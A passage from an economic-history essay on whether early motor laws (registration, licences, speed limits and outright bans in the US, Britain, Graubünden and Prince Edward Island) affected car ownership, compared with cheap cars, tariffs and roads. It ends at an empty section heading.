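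Car ownership grew quickly even though these bills failed. Between 1905 and 1913 the number of motor vehicles in the United States rose sixteenfold, from 78,800 to 1.26 million, while the states went on disagreeing about plates, fees and speeds. Flashbak's *Motor Laws By US State*, which reproduces a motorists' guide of 1910, notes a 12 mph limit in Wisconsin (perhaps only in towns) and no motor laws in New Mexico. The patchwork may have slowed the growth in ownership, but it did not stop it, probably because most driving was local. A ban by an owner's own town could make a car useless, whereas a different rule two states away was an occasional annoyance. State laws that overrode town rules therefore probably did more for ownership than a federal law overriding state rules would have done.

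### Britain's Motor Car Act 1903

The Motor Car Act 1903 gave British motorists roughly the kind of national law that American motorists could not get from Congress. From 1 January 1904, it required owners to register each car with a county or county borough council and display its number. Drivers needed a licence, which anyone aged 17 or over could buy for five shillings without taking a test. Compulsory tests came only in the 1930s. The Act also created an offence of reckless driving and raised the maximum speed from 14 mph to 20 mph.

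Motorists gained more speed than it appears, because the Local Government Board had been holding light cars to 12 mph. They also gained some protection against hostile councils, which could impose a lower limit only after a local inquiry. The police could now record a car's number and prosecute an offence without timing the car over a measured distance. Bystanders got lower limits in some dangerous places, and councils had to put up signs warning drivers of sharp corners and crossroads.

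Motorists disagreed bitterly about the bargain. John Scott-Montagu, the MP who chaired the Automobile Club's working group on the bill, supported keeping a speed limit. The club's chairman, Roger Wallace, wanted none and called him a traitor. In 1906 a majority of a Royal Commission recommended abolishing the limit. The commissioners worried that rural police were using speed traps to raise money rather than to protect people in towns. Parliament had meant the Act to last three years but kept renewing it, including the speed limit, until 1930.

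The registers can't show whether the Act sped up British motoring, because registration began with the Act. By 1 April 1904 owners had registered 28,073 cars and motorcycles in England and Wales and 1,903 in Scotland, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1905). The minister declined to estimate how many were in use.

### Licences by post

American states adopted registration quickly and licences slowly. Flink counts thirty-six states with compulsory registration by 1910. In 1909 only twelve states and the District of Columbia required every driver to have a licence, and seven more required one of professional chauffeurs. In the vast majority of these states a driver could get a licence by post. The form usually asked for little more than a name, an address, an age and the type of car the applicant claimed they could drive. An early statute in the Maryland State Archives accepted the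 owner's sworn statement that the driver was competent. Chicago tried to examine motorists, but an Illinois court struck down its ordinance because the city had no power to impose that burden on one class of street users.

Motorists themselves wanted something stricter. From about 1905, Flink writes, they campaigned for every driver to hold a licence and pass an examination, but state governments hesitated. Pinski (2022), in *Right or Privilege?*, a history of the Californian licence, suggests that early car owners feared cities would prohibit their cars as they had prohibited steam cars, so they helped write rules they could accept. The power to suspend a licence let motoring groups blame the danger on a reckless minority while everybody else went on driving. A Georgia court drew the same distinction when it ruled that cars were not dangerous in themselves and that the thing to fear was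 "the ferocity of those who drive them."

If Pinski is right, licences helped cars to spread by making the public more willing to tolerate them, and could have done so without making anybody a better driver. But this argument is about what motorists feared and wanted, and leaves open whether American legislatures would have banned cars without licensing. The thirty or so states that did not require ordinary drivers to have a licence in 1909 did not ban cars.

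### Why motorists wanted higher fees

Motorists at first resented registration, which existed mainly to identify speeders. Flink finds that after 1905 they came to favour higher, annual fees because most states spent the money on roads. Ordinary compliance costs go to paperwork or inspectors, but much of what motorists paid in fees came back to them as better roads, which made the cars they already owned more useful.

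According to ND Studies' *Section 3*, part of a course on North Dakota's history, three towns in the state issued plates in 1910 and 1911 for two or three dollars each. In 1911 the state replaced these local schemes with a single registration costing one dollar, so the uniform rule was cheaper for owners in those towns. The state shared the revenue with the counties, which used it to build and maintain roads and bridges. Owners registered 7,220 cars and trucks that year.

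Drivers objected more to fees in states where they were only visiting. Huddy complained that New Jersey charged ten dollars a year to register a car and another four for permission to drive, compared with two dollars in New York. He considered the New Jersey fees illegal because, in his view, a licence fee should not exceed the cost of regulation. That principle would also have ruled out the road-building fees that many motorists were asking for.

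Fees kept rising with the number of cars. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor-Vehicle and Motor-Carrier Tax Receipts by Years, 1921-1995* (1997) reports $110 million in registration fees for 1921, or about $10.50 per vehicle. Even a cheap car like Ford's Model N had cost $600 in 1906, and vehicle numbers grew almost twentyfold in the ten years to 1920, so the fees seem unlikely to have kept many buyers away. It is harder to tell how much the roads themselves added to car ownership, because prices and incomes were changing at the same time.

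### Speed limits and the farmers

Flink generally considers early American motor law too lenient. He thinks state laws usually reflected the ideas of the automobile clubs, which lobbied hard to prevent hostile laws. In 1902 only four states had special rules for cars, and none of them set a limit below 15 mph on the open road. Towns allowed 6 to 8 mph in business districts and 10 to 12 mph elsewhere, about the top speed of horse traffic. By 1906 most states had limits of 20 to 25 mph on the open road, which Flink considers the very limit of safety on narrow dirt roads full of horses.

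Flink dates the peak of restrictive speed laws to 1905 and 1906. After that, legislators relaxed them as more people bought cars. North Dakota fits this pattern, with a limit outside towns of 25 mph in 1905 and 30 mph in 1911. Ownership rose as the limits loosened, but in Flink's account the rise in ownership caused the loosening.

Flink also argues that most Americans who complained about motorists were complaining about speed. In 1902 the lawyer for the Long Island Protective Society, one of the fiercest anti-speeding groups, said that the car was here to stay and that many of the society's members owned one. Farmers were angrier, because cars frightened animals and covered crops and houses in dust. Flink argues that their hostility was local and mostly limited to the years 1904 to 1906. In November 1905 the National Grange, the main farmers' organisation, resolved that the car was an innovation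 "which must be accepted."

This picture is probably too kind in places. Some of Flink's witnesses are trade journals, such as *Horseless Age*, whose editors had an interest in calling fanatical opposition rare. "Must be accepted" also sounds more like resignation than welcome. Marin County's ordinance kept careful drivers off the road at night as well as speeders, and the Massachusetts closures applied at any speed. Pinski describes pedestrians denouncing "maniac drivers" and their expensive playthings. Flink admits that feeling was extreme in some localities, but he claims these were exceptions. The growth in ownership supports him, as does the rapid sale of cars to farmers after 1906. Outright, lasting bans like those in Prince Edward Island and the Swiss canton of Graubünden did not become the norm in America.

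Flink also suggests that leniency helped the car to spread. European governments set national standards for vehicles and drivers, which he thinks were clearly better for safety, whereas American buyers could get cars that were cheap "if unsafe, by European standards." Drivers who had never faced an examination could also believe that anyone could drive. This counts against the idea that safety rules helped the car to spread, though Flink gives more weight to America's higher and more evenly spread incomes. Britain complicates the contrast between strict Europe and lenient America, because its national code let untested drivers buy a licence. Under that code, British car ownership was well ahead of France's.

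### Early and late licensing states

American states introduced driving licences at such different times that they look like a natural experiment. *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), a federal table, dates Missouri's first licence law to 1903 and its first examination to 1952. Rhode Island introduced both in 1908, while South Dakota introduced licences in 1954 and examinations in 1959. Car ownership should have grown faster after the law in an early state than in a neighbour that waited if licences made people more willing to buy or tolerate cars, and more slowly if licences were a burden.

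Some of the table's dates are uncertain because other sources differ. The table lists nine states with licence laws by 1909, while Flink counts twelve. It gives 1925 for the District of Columbia, which Flink already includes in 1909. It dates Pennsylvania's law to 1909, but Huddy reports that drivers there needed licences from January 1906. It gives 1937 for Maine, but the Maine Legislature's *An Act relating to the registration and use of motor vehicles* (1911) shows that senators had a bill to license drivers before them in 1911, though its outcome is unclear.

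Missouri is the most misleading case because its early licence was a county permit that certified no skill and that drivers had to buy again at each county line. Comparing Missouri with Illinois, which looks like a perfect match because it had no licence law until 1939, would measure the effect of something closer to a toll.

Somebody probably produced the early ownership figures for some states by dividing a national estimate among them in fixed shares, in which case the figures cannot show the effect of a state law, however large. In FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Registrations, by States, 1900-1995* (1997), Connecticut, which licensed drivers from 1907, has between 2.00 and 2.01 times as many cars as Colorado, which waited until 1931, in every year from 1907 to 1912. The ratio then drops to 1.53 in 1913. Real counts in two states 1,700 miles apart would not stay in such a constant ratio for six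 years.

That leaves laws passed from about 1913 onwards. California introduced licences in 1913 and neighbouring Arizona in 1927. Colorado, which touches Arizona at a single point, followed in 1931. The table gives the average yearly growth in registered vehicles, without motorcycles where the states counted them separately:

| Pair, with year of first licence law | Period | State that licensed first | State that licensed later |
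|---|---|---|---|
| California (1913), Arizona (1927) | 1910–13, before California's law | 39% | 62% |
| | 1913–17 | 27% | 54% |
| | 1913–20 | 25% | 38% |
| Arizona (1927), Colorado (1931) | 1923–27, before Arizona's law | 13% | 9% |
| | 1927–31 | 7% | 4% |

Arizona was growing faster than California before either state had licences, because it started with far fewer cars. Its lead in growth widened a little up to 1917, which would suggest that licences slowed California's growth. But by 1920 the lead had shrunk to little more than half its original size, which would suggest that they helped. Because the answer depends on the end date, this comparison doesn't show whether licences helped or hurt. In the second pair, Arizona grew faster than Colorado by a similar margin before and after its law, and the comparison runs into the Depression.

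Growth in a single year can be even more misleading. California's registrations rose 31 percent in 1913 and only 3 percent in 1914, just after the licence law, but much of that slowdown may reflect a change in counting rather than licences putting people off. The series first lists motorcycles separately in 1914, when California had 24,709 of them. If the 1913 total included motorcycles, the true growth in 1914 was about 24 percent.

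Even a crude comparison can rule out a very large effect from licensing. In 1920, seven years after its licence law, California had about 170 vehicles per 1,000 people, based on census populations, against 104 in Arizona and 87 in the country as a whole. California's licence, which required no examination until 1927, plainly did not prevent mass ownership. Comparing neighbouring states cannot detect an effect of a few percent either way, but a form that people filled in without a test is unlikely to have had a larger one.

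Flink does not estimate how licence laws affected car ownership, and it isn't clear that any economist has. A proper study would use every state, start no earlier than 1913, and allow for income, population, roads and the price of cars. It would also have to account for why some states acted early. Of the eleven states with licence laws by 1914 in the federal table, nine lie in the north-east between Vermont and Maryland, so comparing early and late states largely means comparing that region with the rest of the country. Comparisons within the region would be more convincing. For example, Rhode Island began examining drivers in 1908, while neighbouring Massachusetts, which had required licences since 1903, did not examine ordinary motorists until 1920.

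## Places that banned cars: Graubünden and Prince Edward Island

A ban keeps cars off the road while it lasts, but its effect after it ends is less clear. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned private cars from nearly all its roads from 1900 to 1925. Prince Edward Island, Canada's smallest province, banned them in 1908 and lifted the ban in stages from 1913. Because both places eventually allowed cars, they can help show whether an early ban reduces car ownership in the long run and what makes a hostile community change its mind.

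### Graubünden votes again and again

On 17 August 1900 the government of Graubünden banned cars from every road in the canton. Its reason, quoted in the Swiss Federal Court's later judgment on the ban, *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920* (1920), was that cars had endangered mail coaches and other horse traffic, and further incidents could end in catastrophe. The government still issued a few revocable permits. In November 1906 the cantonal parliament voted to open certain stretches of road to motorists who paid a 50-franc fee and obeyed special rules. Opponents forced a popular vote, held on 13 October 1907 (Landwehr 2024, *Graubünden*), and the voters rejected the measure.

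The government tried again in 1910, but parliament agreed to open only the road from the cantonal border to Chur, the capital. Even that provoked a popular initiative. The resulting law of March 1911 banned cars, lorries and motorcycles on all roads and took away the government's power to grant permits.

Graubünden could not keep out every motor vehicle, because the Swiss Confederation controlled the army and the post office. Army vehicles were exempt from the start, and the post office began a bus service between Reichenau and Flims in June 1919. In 1918 the federal government used its wartime powers to let the canton license vehicles that carried food, wood and coal, and later vehicles for medical use. The canton licensed 22 such vehicles.

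As those powers were about to lapse, the cantonal authorities proposed a permanent compromise that would admit motor vehicles only for listed purposes, on selected roads and under strict police rules. On 21 March 1920 voters rejected it by 14,644 to 6,754. A group of residents, some of whom had held wartime permits, asked the Federal Court to strike down the ban, arguing that no other canton still closed its territory completely to cars. The court dismissed the case. It ruled that the canton had serious public reasons for the ban and that weighing them against the car's advantages was not the court's job.

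Popular accounts disagree about how many votes Graubünden held. Zwischengas' *Das Jahrhundert des Automobils*, an article on an exhibition by the historian Simon Bundi, counts seven. Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses* counts ten and says that voters refused any relaxation in the first nine. The claim about the first nine cannot be quite right, because in June 1923 voters approved a law that opened some roads to cars on a trial basis. The law expired at the end of 1924, and the 1911 ban came back into force.

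Graubünden lifted its car ban for good on 21 June 1925, with 52 percent of voters in favour. Some people suspected the authorities of choosing June because farmers would be away in the mountain pastures and unable to vote. Nobody seems to have proved this, but the vote was close enough that the farmers' absence could have changed the result. If turnout was the same as in 1920, about 430 voters changing sides would have reversed it.

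### Horses, dust and the railway

Safety was the official reason for Graubünden's ban in 1900, and it seems to have been sincere. Rosenfluh's *Als die Autos skifahren lernten* (2018) quotes a government message that blamed foreign motorists for real danger and serious nuisance in the Engadin, the high valley around St. Moritz. The mountain roads were narrow, and a horse that bolted could take a carriage and its passengers over the edge. The motorists were mostly rich visitors, and the people they put at risk were mostly residents who neither owned a car nor expected to, so the harm was almost entirely external.

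The Federal Court took that harm seriously. It said that dust, fumes and danger to other road users were worse in a mountain canton, especially while the law did not hold motorists to a stricter standard of liability. Opponents of the car made the same complaint in a leaflet that Rosenfluh reproduces. They asked who would pay farmers for crops spoiled by dust, who would pay householders for the fall in the value of their houses, and who would bring the dead back to life.

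Money was also a concern in Graubünden, Switzerland's largest and most thinly populated canton. According to *Graubünden's hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive* (Steiner, 2025), Bundi found that many people doubted whether so few taxpayers could pay for roads fit for cars. Their doubts were justified. In 1931, the canton spent 4.2 million francs on roads, according to the federal yearbook, *Statistisches Jahrbuch der Schweiz* (Eidgenössisches Statistisches Amt, 1932). Charges on motorists, including the canton's share of the petrol duty, brought in 1.1 million francs, or 26 percent of the cost. Across all the cantons, such charges covered 43 percent.

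The canton had also invested heavily in the Rhaetian Railway, which saw motor vehicles as competitors for freight. Steiner reports that even after 1925 the canton barred vans and lorries from valleys that trains could reach. Lorries were no more dangerous in those valleys than elsewhere, so the rule was meant to protect the railway. Local hauliers also feared for their livelihoods, and many resorts at first supported the ban because their guests came for quiet. Safety concerns probably started the ban, but it is hard to explain why it lasted 25 years by safety alone.

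### Prince Edward Island opens its roads a few days at a time

Prince Edward Island had only seven cars when its legislature banned them in March 1908. Mullally writes in *The Machine in the Garden* that the island was the only province or state to ban motoring completely, and that politicians of both parties regarded the car as "a fad of millionaires and fools." Offenders faced a $500 fine or six months in jail. Farmers complained that cars terrified their horses and made trips to market or church unsafe.

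Stewart (1978), in *The Island Meets the Auto*, asks whether Prince Edward Island's car ban was ludicrous, as some historians of the island have implied, or a natural response to local conditions. There is a fairly good case that it was reasonable. Nearly everyone on the island depended on horses and almost nobody had a car, so the ban was no burden to most voters.

Businessmen in Charlottetown and Summerside wanted the ban lifted, claiming it cost the island $90,000 in tourist trade. In April 1913 the province partly lifted it, requiring owners to register their cars and letting them drive on Mondays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. The other days were for markets, shopping and church. Farmers protested that nobody had consulted them, and that summer each school district voted on whether to return to the full ban. Contemporary reports estimated that over 90 percent of voters wanted to. The government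 suppressed the official results.

For the next few years each district could decide whether to allow cars, a power that New York had taken away from its towns in 1901. Some motorists drove through one district and then hired horses to tow the car through the next. Frank Tuplin, a wealthy fox breeder, lived in Summerside, which did not allow cars. He sent his to Charlottetown by train, drove it around for the day and brought it home the same way. Later the province let a district open its roads if 75 percent of its residents signed a petition.

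In 1917 Prince Edward Island's legislature split 14 to 14 on a bill to end the ban across the island, and the Speaker broke the tie in favor of the bill. The last restrictions ended in 1918 or 1919, depending on the account, though some farmers kept blocking roads for a few years.

The 1913 timetable kept cars off the roads on the days when farm families travelled most, which suggests that islanders really were afraid of meeting one. But contempt for millionaires was also a motive, and neither registration nor the timetable satisfied the farmers.

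### How far ownership caught up

The Canada Year Book figures published by Statistics Canada show 50 registered vehicles on Prince Edward Island in 1916, 303 in 1917 and 967 in 1919. Statistics Canada also gives the number of people per vehicle in each province for 1926, which can be used to calculate the population. The table uses those 1926 populations for every year, so the rows for other years are approximate.

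| Vehicles per 1,000 people | Prince Edward Island | Nova Scotia | New Brunswick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| 1919 | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| 1924 | 30 | 39 | 49 |
| 1926 | 40 | 48 | 53 |
| 1929 | 71 | 74 | 78 |
| 1931 | 90 | 81 | 83 |

In 1916 car ownership on Prince Edward Island was about four years behind Nova Scotia's, which had passed the same level by 1912. Five years after the ban ended, the island was two years behind, and after ten years it was less than one year behind. By 1931 it had overtaken both neighbouring provinces. All three had low car ownership by Canadian standards. The national figure in 1926 was 89 vehicles per 1,000 people, less than half the American one. But its neighbours are the right comparison for a small, rural province on the Atlantic coast, and by that comparison eleven years of prohibition had no lasting effect on car ownership.

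Graubünden's recovery is harder to judge. Steiner reports 136 passenger cars in the canton at the end of 1925, six months after the vote. The federal yearbook lists 954 at the end of 1931, a sevenfold increase, while the number in Switzerland little more than doubled. Swissinfo reports a tenfold increase in vehicles over those six years, perhaps because it counts other types as well. Graubünden's passenger cars per head rose from about 15 percent of the Swiss average to about half.

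The cantons around it had more cars by then, with one exception:

| Canton, end of 1931 | Cars, buses and lorries per 1,000 people | With motorcycles and tractors |
|---|---|---|
| Graubünden | 8.8 | 15 |
| Uri | 8.2 | 14 |
| Glarus | 12.5 | 20 |
| St. Gallen | 13.7 | 21 |
| Ticino | 17.9 | 30 |
| Switzerland | 20.0 | 32 |

Graubünden looks badly delayed next to St. Gallen and Ticino, but normal for the high Alps next to Uri and Valais, a mountain canton that does not border it and had 8.9 cars, buses and lorries per 1,000 people. According to Landwehr, Uri banned motor traffic on its Alpine roads in 1901 and restricted the Gotthard pass until 1917, which may have held back vehicle ownership there too. Valais is therefore probably the better comparison, and it suggests that mountains and a scattered population, rather than the ban, caused most of the gap that remained in 1931.

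By a rough estimate, Graubünden had about 300 fewer passenger cars in 1925 because of the ban. It had 136, and would have had about 430 if its share of Swiss passenger cars had been the same as in 1931. The true shortfall was larger if the canton was still catching up in 1931, but even double the estimate would be small in a population of about 125,000. Steiner reports that Graubünden now has more cars per head than the Swiss average, so the ban had no visible long-term effect on ownership.

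The bans probably did little lasting damage because few people anywhere could afford a car at the time. By the time Prince Edward Island's farmers dropped their opposition, mass production had made cars affordable for ordinary families. The islanders missed the expensive, unreliable early models and could buy the cheap ones almost as soon as their neighbours did. A ban of the same length in a period of mass ownership would have kept far more people from driving.

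### What changed people's minds

Graubünden and Prince Edward Island rejected cars even when their governments offered to regulate them. Graubünden's voters rejected a fee and special driving rules in 1907, and in 1920 more than two thirds of them rejected a much stricter scheme. Prince Edward Islanders rejected a 1913 proposal to register cars and allow them only three days a week. Each time, the public preferred having no cars at all to roughly the kind of regulation that should have made them tolerate cars if the brakes story were right.

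Opinion changed for other reasons. In Graubünden, the First World War took horses away and made lorries necessary. Doctors wanted cars to reach patients in remote valleys. Post buses gave people who would never own a car a reason to want motor vehicles on the road, and resorts began to fear that guests would go elsewhere. On Prince Edward Island, fox farming brought in money, and more people saw cars on trips to the mainland or during the war. Exposure seems to have mattered a good deal in both places, since people who had feared cars got used to them.

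Rules may still have helped at the end. The trial law of 1923 opened only some roads, which let sceptics see what happened before they committed themselves. After the 1925 vote, drivers faced limits of 12 km/h in towns and villages and 40 km/h elsewhere, and the canton kept out coaches carrying more than eight people until 1927. With a majority of only 52 percent, almost any concession could have decided the vote. Most likely, restrictions could win over the last few doubters once most of the persuading had been done, but could not persuade a population that saw no use for the car.

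After it let cars in, Graubünden also seems to have wanted more regulation than neighbouring St. Gallen. According to Bundesamt für Statistik's *Politischer Atlas der Schweiz*, 53.2 percent of Graubünden's voters apparently supported a federal law on motor and bicycle traffic in May 1927, compared with 35.5 percent in St. Gallen. The law failed, and Switzerland did not pass one until 1932, so national regulation cannot have led the canton to accept cars in 1925.

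Car ownership cannot have been the reason either, because hardly anyone in Graubünden had a car when the majority voted to allow them. Even on Prince Edward Island there was only about one vehicle for every 90 people in 1919.

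## Cheap cars and good roads: what drove mass ownership, 1908 to 1929

Prince Edward Island's farmers stopped fighting the car just as farmers across North America were starting to buy cars. Cars had become far cheaper, and roads, loans and repair shops were spreading. Economists have roughly estimated the size of some of these changes, so we can compare any effect of safety rules against them.

### A car for farmers

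In their study of Ford's Model T, Eli and colleagues ask why Americans took up the car sooner than anyone else, and why it turned from a luxury into an ordinary purchase between 1909 and 1919. The number of passenger cars per 10,000 Americans rose from fewer than 50 in 1910 to more than 1,800 in 1930. Eli and colleagues compare owning a car in 1909, when there was about one for every 300 people, to owning a yacht today. More than half of the cars sold in 1908 cost over $1,375, and a factory worker earned about $518 a year.

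Ford delivered the first Model T in October 1908. It was light, stood high enough off the ground for rutted roads, and was simple enough for a farmer to repair. In 1913 Ford introduced the moving assembly line, which cut the labour to assemble a chassis from 12.5 hours that summer to 2 hours and 38 minutes in December. The next year Ford's 13,000 workers built 260,722 cars, while 66,350 workers at all the other American firms built 286,770. Adjusted for inflation, the price of a Model T roughly halved between 1909 and 1915 and halved again by 1921. By 1922 Model Ts made up 47 percent of all cars in the United States.

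Those sales don't prove that the Model T enlarged the market, since its buyers might otherwise have bought another car. To check, Eli and colleagues divided the states into four groups by how rural they were. Before the Model T, cars per head grew at similar rates in all four. Between 1908 and 1915, the number of cars per head grew by 840 percent in the least rural group and by 2,050 percent in the most rural. County figures for the start of 1923 fit this pattern. More rural counties had more Model Ts per head, but not more cars of other makes.

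Eli and colleagues concede that rural areas might have taken up cars quickly anyway, or that farmers may have wanted any cheap car rather than the Model T in particular. The second possibility hardly matters here, because low prices would still explain why farmers bought cars.

By 1919 the three states with the most cars per person were South Dakota, Nebraska and Iowa. South Dakota did not require a driving licence until 1954, so licensing cannot have been necessary for mass ownership.

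### Why income came to matter less

Income elasticity is the percentage by which car ownership rises when income rises by one percent. Eli and colleagues estimate that it was 1.70 in 1900, 1.61 in 1909, 0.28 in 1919 and 0.32 in 1929. An elasticity above one is typical of luxuries. If one state had twice the income per head of another, and the poorer state had 10 cars per 1,000 people, the richer state would have about 30 with the 1909 elasticity but only about 12 with the 1919 elasticity.

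These estimates compare American states, holding population density and literacy constant. The 1919 figure is imprecise, and literacy became a much stronger predictor of ownership in the same decade. Eli and colleagues suggest that literacy may be a proxy for how evenly income was spread within a state, so the literacy estimate may include part of income's influence. The fall in income's influence is still too large to be measurement error, and is what one would expect if cheaper cars had become affordable to people on ordinary incomes.

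Cheaper cars probably also changed what non-owners thought of cars. In an earlier draft, Eli and colleagues mention that farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across country roads in 1909 to stop cars. By 1921, most of the California counties with the most vehicles per head were in the rural Central Valley, the region around Sacramento. This change is hard to credit to the driving licences California introduced in 1913, as a defender of the brakes story might, because South Dakota's farmers went through the same change without licences. Buying a car also gives a farmer a much stronger reason to put up with cars than hearing that drivers now need a licence.

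### Across the Canadian border

Americans also led the world in telephones and radios, but by much less than in cars. In 1929 Germany had 30 percent as many telephones per head as the United States, but only 4 percent as many motor vehicles. The First World War may not fully explain Europe's lag, since neutral Switzerland also fell from 11 percent of the American level of vehicle ownership in 1913 to 8 percent in 1929.

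Canada is a better comparison. It fought in the war too, yet its car registrations grew faster than American ones between 1914 and 1918. Most Canadian provinces still had far fewer cars than the states next to them:

| Cars per 1,000 people | 1919, Canadian side | 1919, US side | 1929, Canadian side | 1929, US side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia and Washington | 45 | 101 | 119 | 244 |
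| Saskatchewan and Montana | 82 | 96 | 124 | 215 |
| Manitoba and North Dakota | 52 | 126 | 100 | 238 |
| Ontario and Michigan | 45 | 79 | 142 | 252 |
| Quebec and Vermont | 13 | 69 | 51 | 235 |
| New Brunswick and Maine | 21 | 62 | 69 | 186 |
| Canada and United States | 38 | 63 | 102 | 188 |

Higher incomes explain only part of why Americans had more cars per head than Canadians. American output per head was about 50 percent higher on average between 1909 and 1929. If the 1929 income elasticity of 0.32 holds across the border, that would give Americans about 14 percent more cars per head, but they had 84 percent more. In 1929 Canada also had a higher income per head than ten American states, yet fewer cars per head than every state except Alabama. Population density doesn't explain the gap either, because Manitoba was no more crowded than North Dakota.

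Price is the most likely explanation. In 1914 a five-seat Model T cost $550 in Detroit and $650 in Toronto. In 1922 it cost $348 in Detroit and $535 across the river in Windsor, Ontario. Until 1926 Canada charged a 35 percent tariff on imported cars and about 30 percent on parts. Ford made cars in Windsor, but its 1922 price there exceeded the Detroit price by more than the tariff. Eli and colleagues cannot fully explain the gap, since engineers could cross the river freely and Henry Ford thought the Canadian plant was big enough to be efficient.

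Eli and colleagues concluded from newspaper advertisements in 18 countries in 1914 and 19 in 1922 that the Model T cost roughly 20 to 150 percent more abroad. A few of the prices they list are higher, such as $1,158 in New South Wales in 1922, more than three times the Detroit price.

Stricter motor laws probably don't explain why Canadians owned fewer cars than Americans. Eli and colleagues do not compare the laws, but each province and state wrote its own, so provinces from the Pacific to the Atlantic would all have had to be much stricter than the neighbouring states. Canada was slightly ahead of the United States in registering cars, which every province except Prince Edward Island was doing by 1909, but registration is unlikely to have halved car ownership.

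### Tariffs, fuel and incomes in 23 countries

Cheng, Crucini and colleagues (2025), in *Early 20th century American exceptionalism*, look at 23 countries, using records of the passenger cars that the United States exported between 1913 and 1940. They estimate the number of cars in each country by adding up imports and home production and assuming that a fifth of the cars wore out every year. By the end of the 1920s, the United States had 46 times as many cars per head as the median country. The median country was much poorer than Canada or Britain, since the list includes Peru and the Philippines.

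Cheng and colleagues find that in the median country, the exporter's markup, shipping and the tariff each added about 20 percent to the cost of a car. Retailers' margins added about 30 percent, and more expensive fuel, mostly due to petrol taxes, added more than 100 percent. They calculate that removing these costs and the differences in income would eliminate over 80 percent of the gap in car ownership with the United States.

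In the 2022 revision of their working paper, Cheng and colleagues estimate that a one percent fall in price raises ownership by 3.8 percent and a one percent rise in income raises it by 3.1 percent. Their model predicts an American lead of 42 to 1, close to the actual figure. Giving every country American incomes cuts the lead to 7.1 to 1. Removing differences in fuel costs then cuts it to 2.8 to 1, and removing differences in other costs cuts it to 2.3 to 1. The falling American price accounted for 64 percent of the change in ownership over time in the median country, and income accounted for 22 percent.

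The total is more believable than the split between causes, which changed between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the first version, from 2019, Cheng and colleagues attributed 62 percent of the gap to markups, tariffs and other price frictions and 38 percent to income. In the revised version, income makes the largest single contribution.

The elasticities also look too high for Canada. With an income elasticity of 3.1, Americans' 50 percent advantage in income would have given them 3.5 times as many cars as Canadians, but they had less than twice as many. With a price elasticity of 3.8, the 1914 price difference between Toronto and Detroit would explain the whole gap by itself, and the 1922 difference between Windsor and Detroit would leave Canada with only a fifth of the American level. One reason may be that Cheng and colleagues estimate their elasticities largely from changes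 over time, including the Depression, when incomes collapsed and people put off buying cars, while Eli and colleagues compare states in a single year.

The fuel figure also overstates what foreign motorists lost. Cheng and colleagues multiply the ratio of foreign to American petrol prices by 0.765, which is an American's yearly fuel bill divided by the yearly cost of the car itself, so a country with American petrol prices would still have a fuel cost of 76.5 percent. Where petrol cost twice as much as in America, keeping a car would have cost about 43 percent more in total, which is still a heavy burden.

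If these estimates are even roughly right, governments outside the United States slowed the spread of the car, mainly through taxes that had little to do with safety. Tariffs and petrol taxes both raised revenue, and tariffs also protected local manufacturers.

### Roads, credit and dealers

The effect of roads is harder to assess than that of prices, because better roads lead people to buy cars and car owners then demand better roads. *Transportation Revolution* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2021) calls this a "classic endogeneity problem". In 1929 Maine had 388 miles of paved road, while New Brunswick and Nova Scotia together had 52. Maine also had nearly three times as many cars per head as either province, but we can't tell from these figures alone which difference came first.

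One way to separate the two is to look for pressure to build roads that did not come from motorists. Hugill (1982), in *Good Roads and the Automobile in the United States 1880-1929*, describes a good deal of it. The League of American Wheelmen, a cyclists' organisation, campaigned for smooth roads before there were cars to use them. Farmers wanted cheaper transport to market, and the Post Office gave them another reason to press for good roads by refusing to deliver mail to farms on bad ones. Its rural routes grew from fewer than 8,000 in 1902 to more than 32,000 in 1905. New Jersey set up the first state highway department in 1891, and Massachusetts followed in 1892.

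This pressure produced few roads at first. Massachusetts had 109 miles of improved highway at the end of 1896, after spending about $11,000 a mile on that year's construction. New York later issued bonds for $100 million to build some 10,000 miles, but Hugill finds that only one of the four parts of its network directly served farmers. The others served wealthy motorists who commuted, toured or drove between cities. Cars then damaged the roads, because compacted stone could carry waggons but not fast cars. By 1907 the Massachusetts highway commission was complaining about the "destructive work of automobiles."

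Good roads probably helped the early, expensive cars more than the Model T. California and Massachusetts, which had set up highway departments in the 1890s, were among the three states with the most cars per head in 1909. Ten years later the leaders were farm states on the Plains and in the Midwest, where most states set up highway departments after 1900. The Model T sold well where roads were bad because it could cope with them. By the 1920s motorists were paying for many of the new roads through fuel taxes and registration fees.

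Credit and dealers both encouraged car buying and grew in response to it. Loans let people buy cars they could not pay for at once, and carmakers set up lending companies because so many people wanted cars. Ford had 1,500 dealers in early 1909 and about 9,400 in 1923. A nearby dealer made a car easier to buy and repair, but dealers also went where customers already were. Credit is unlikely to explain America's lead over Europe at the end of the period, because in 1927 Europeans bought about 61 percent of their new vehicles on instalments, compared with 64 percent of passenger cars in the United States.

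These circles could make a small early difference grow. Eli and colleagues point out that fewer sales this year can mean fewer garages, weaker support for road building and so fewer sales next year. In principle, a law that held back a few hundred early cars could have reduced later sales too. In practice, places that started late tended to catch up. American states with fewer cars in 1919 saw faster percentage growth in the 1920s, and Prince Edward Island caught up with its neighbours within about a decade of lifting its ban. Americans had 595 percent more vehicles per head than the French in 1929, but only 22 percent more in 2020.

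### Trust that makers and neighbours supplied

Carmakers tried to reassure buyers without being legally required to. The Olds tester's 1901 drive from Detroit to New York, for example, gave people some reason to believe that a car would get them home. It hardly addressed the fear of injury that the brakes story is about, but early buyers may well have worried more about breaking down.

Such runs probably did not sell many cars to ordinary families. Eight years after the Olds drive, most people still could not afford a car, however much they trusted it. Sales records from before and after a maker's run would be better evidence, but Eli and colleagues do not examine any.

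Eli and colleagues' evidence about the Model T's reputation concerns reliability rather than safety. Ford boasted that his cars were "always going" through sand, mud and snow. In a joke of the time, a man asked to be buried with his Ford because it had never failed to get him out of a hole. Only about 4 percent of the price went on advertising, selling and overheads, and Eli and colleagues think word of mouth was part of the reason sales grew. If so, buyers learned to trust the car largely from neighbours who owned one. That did not require a safety rule, although a rule could still have mattered to people who did not want a car.

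### How much is left for rules to explain

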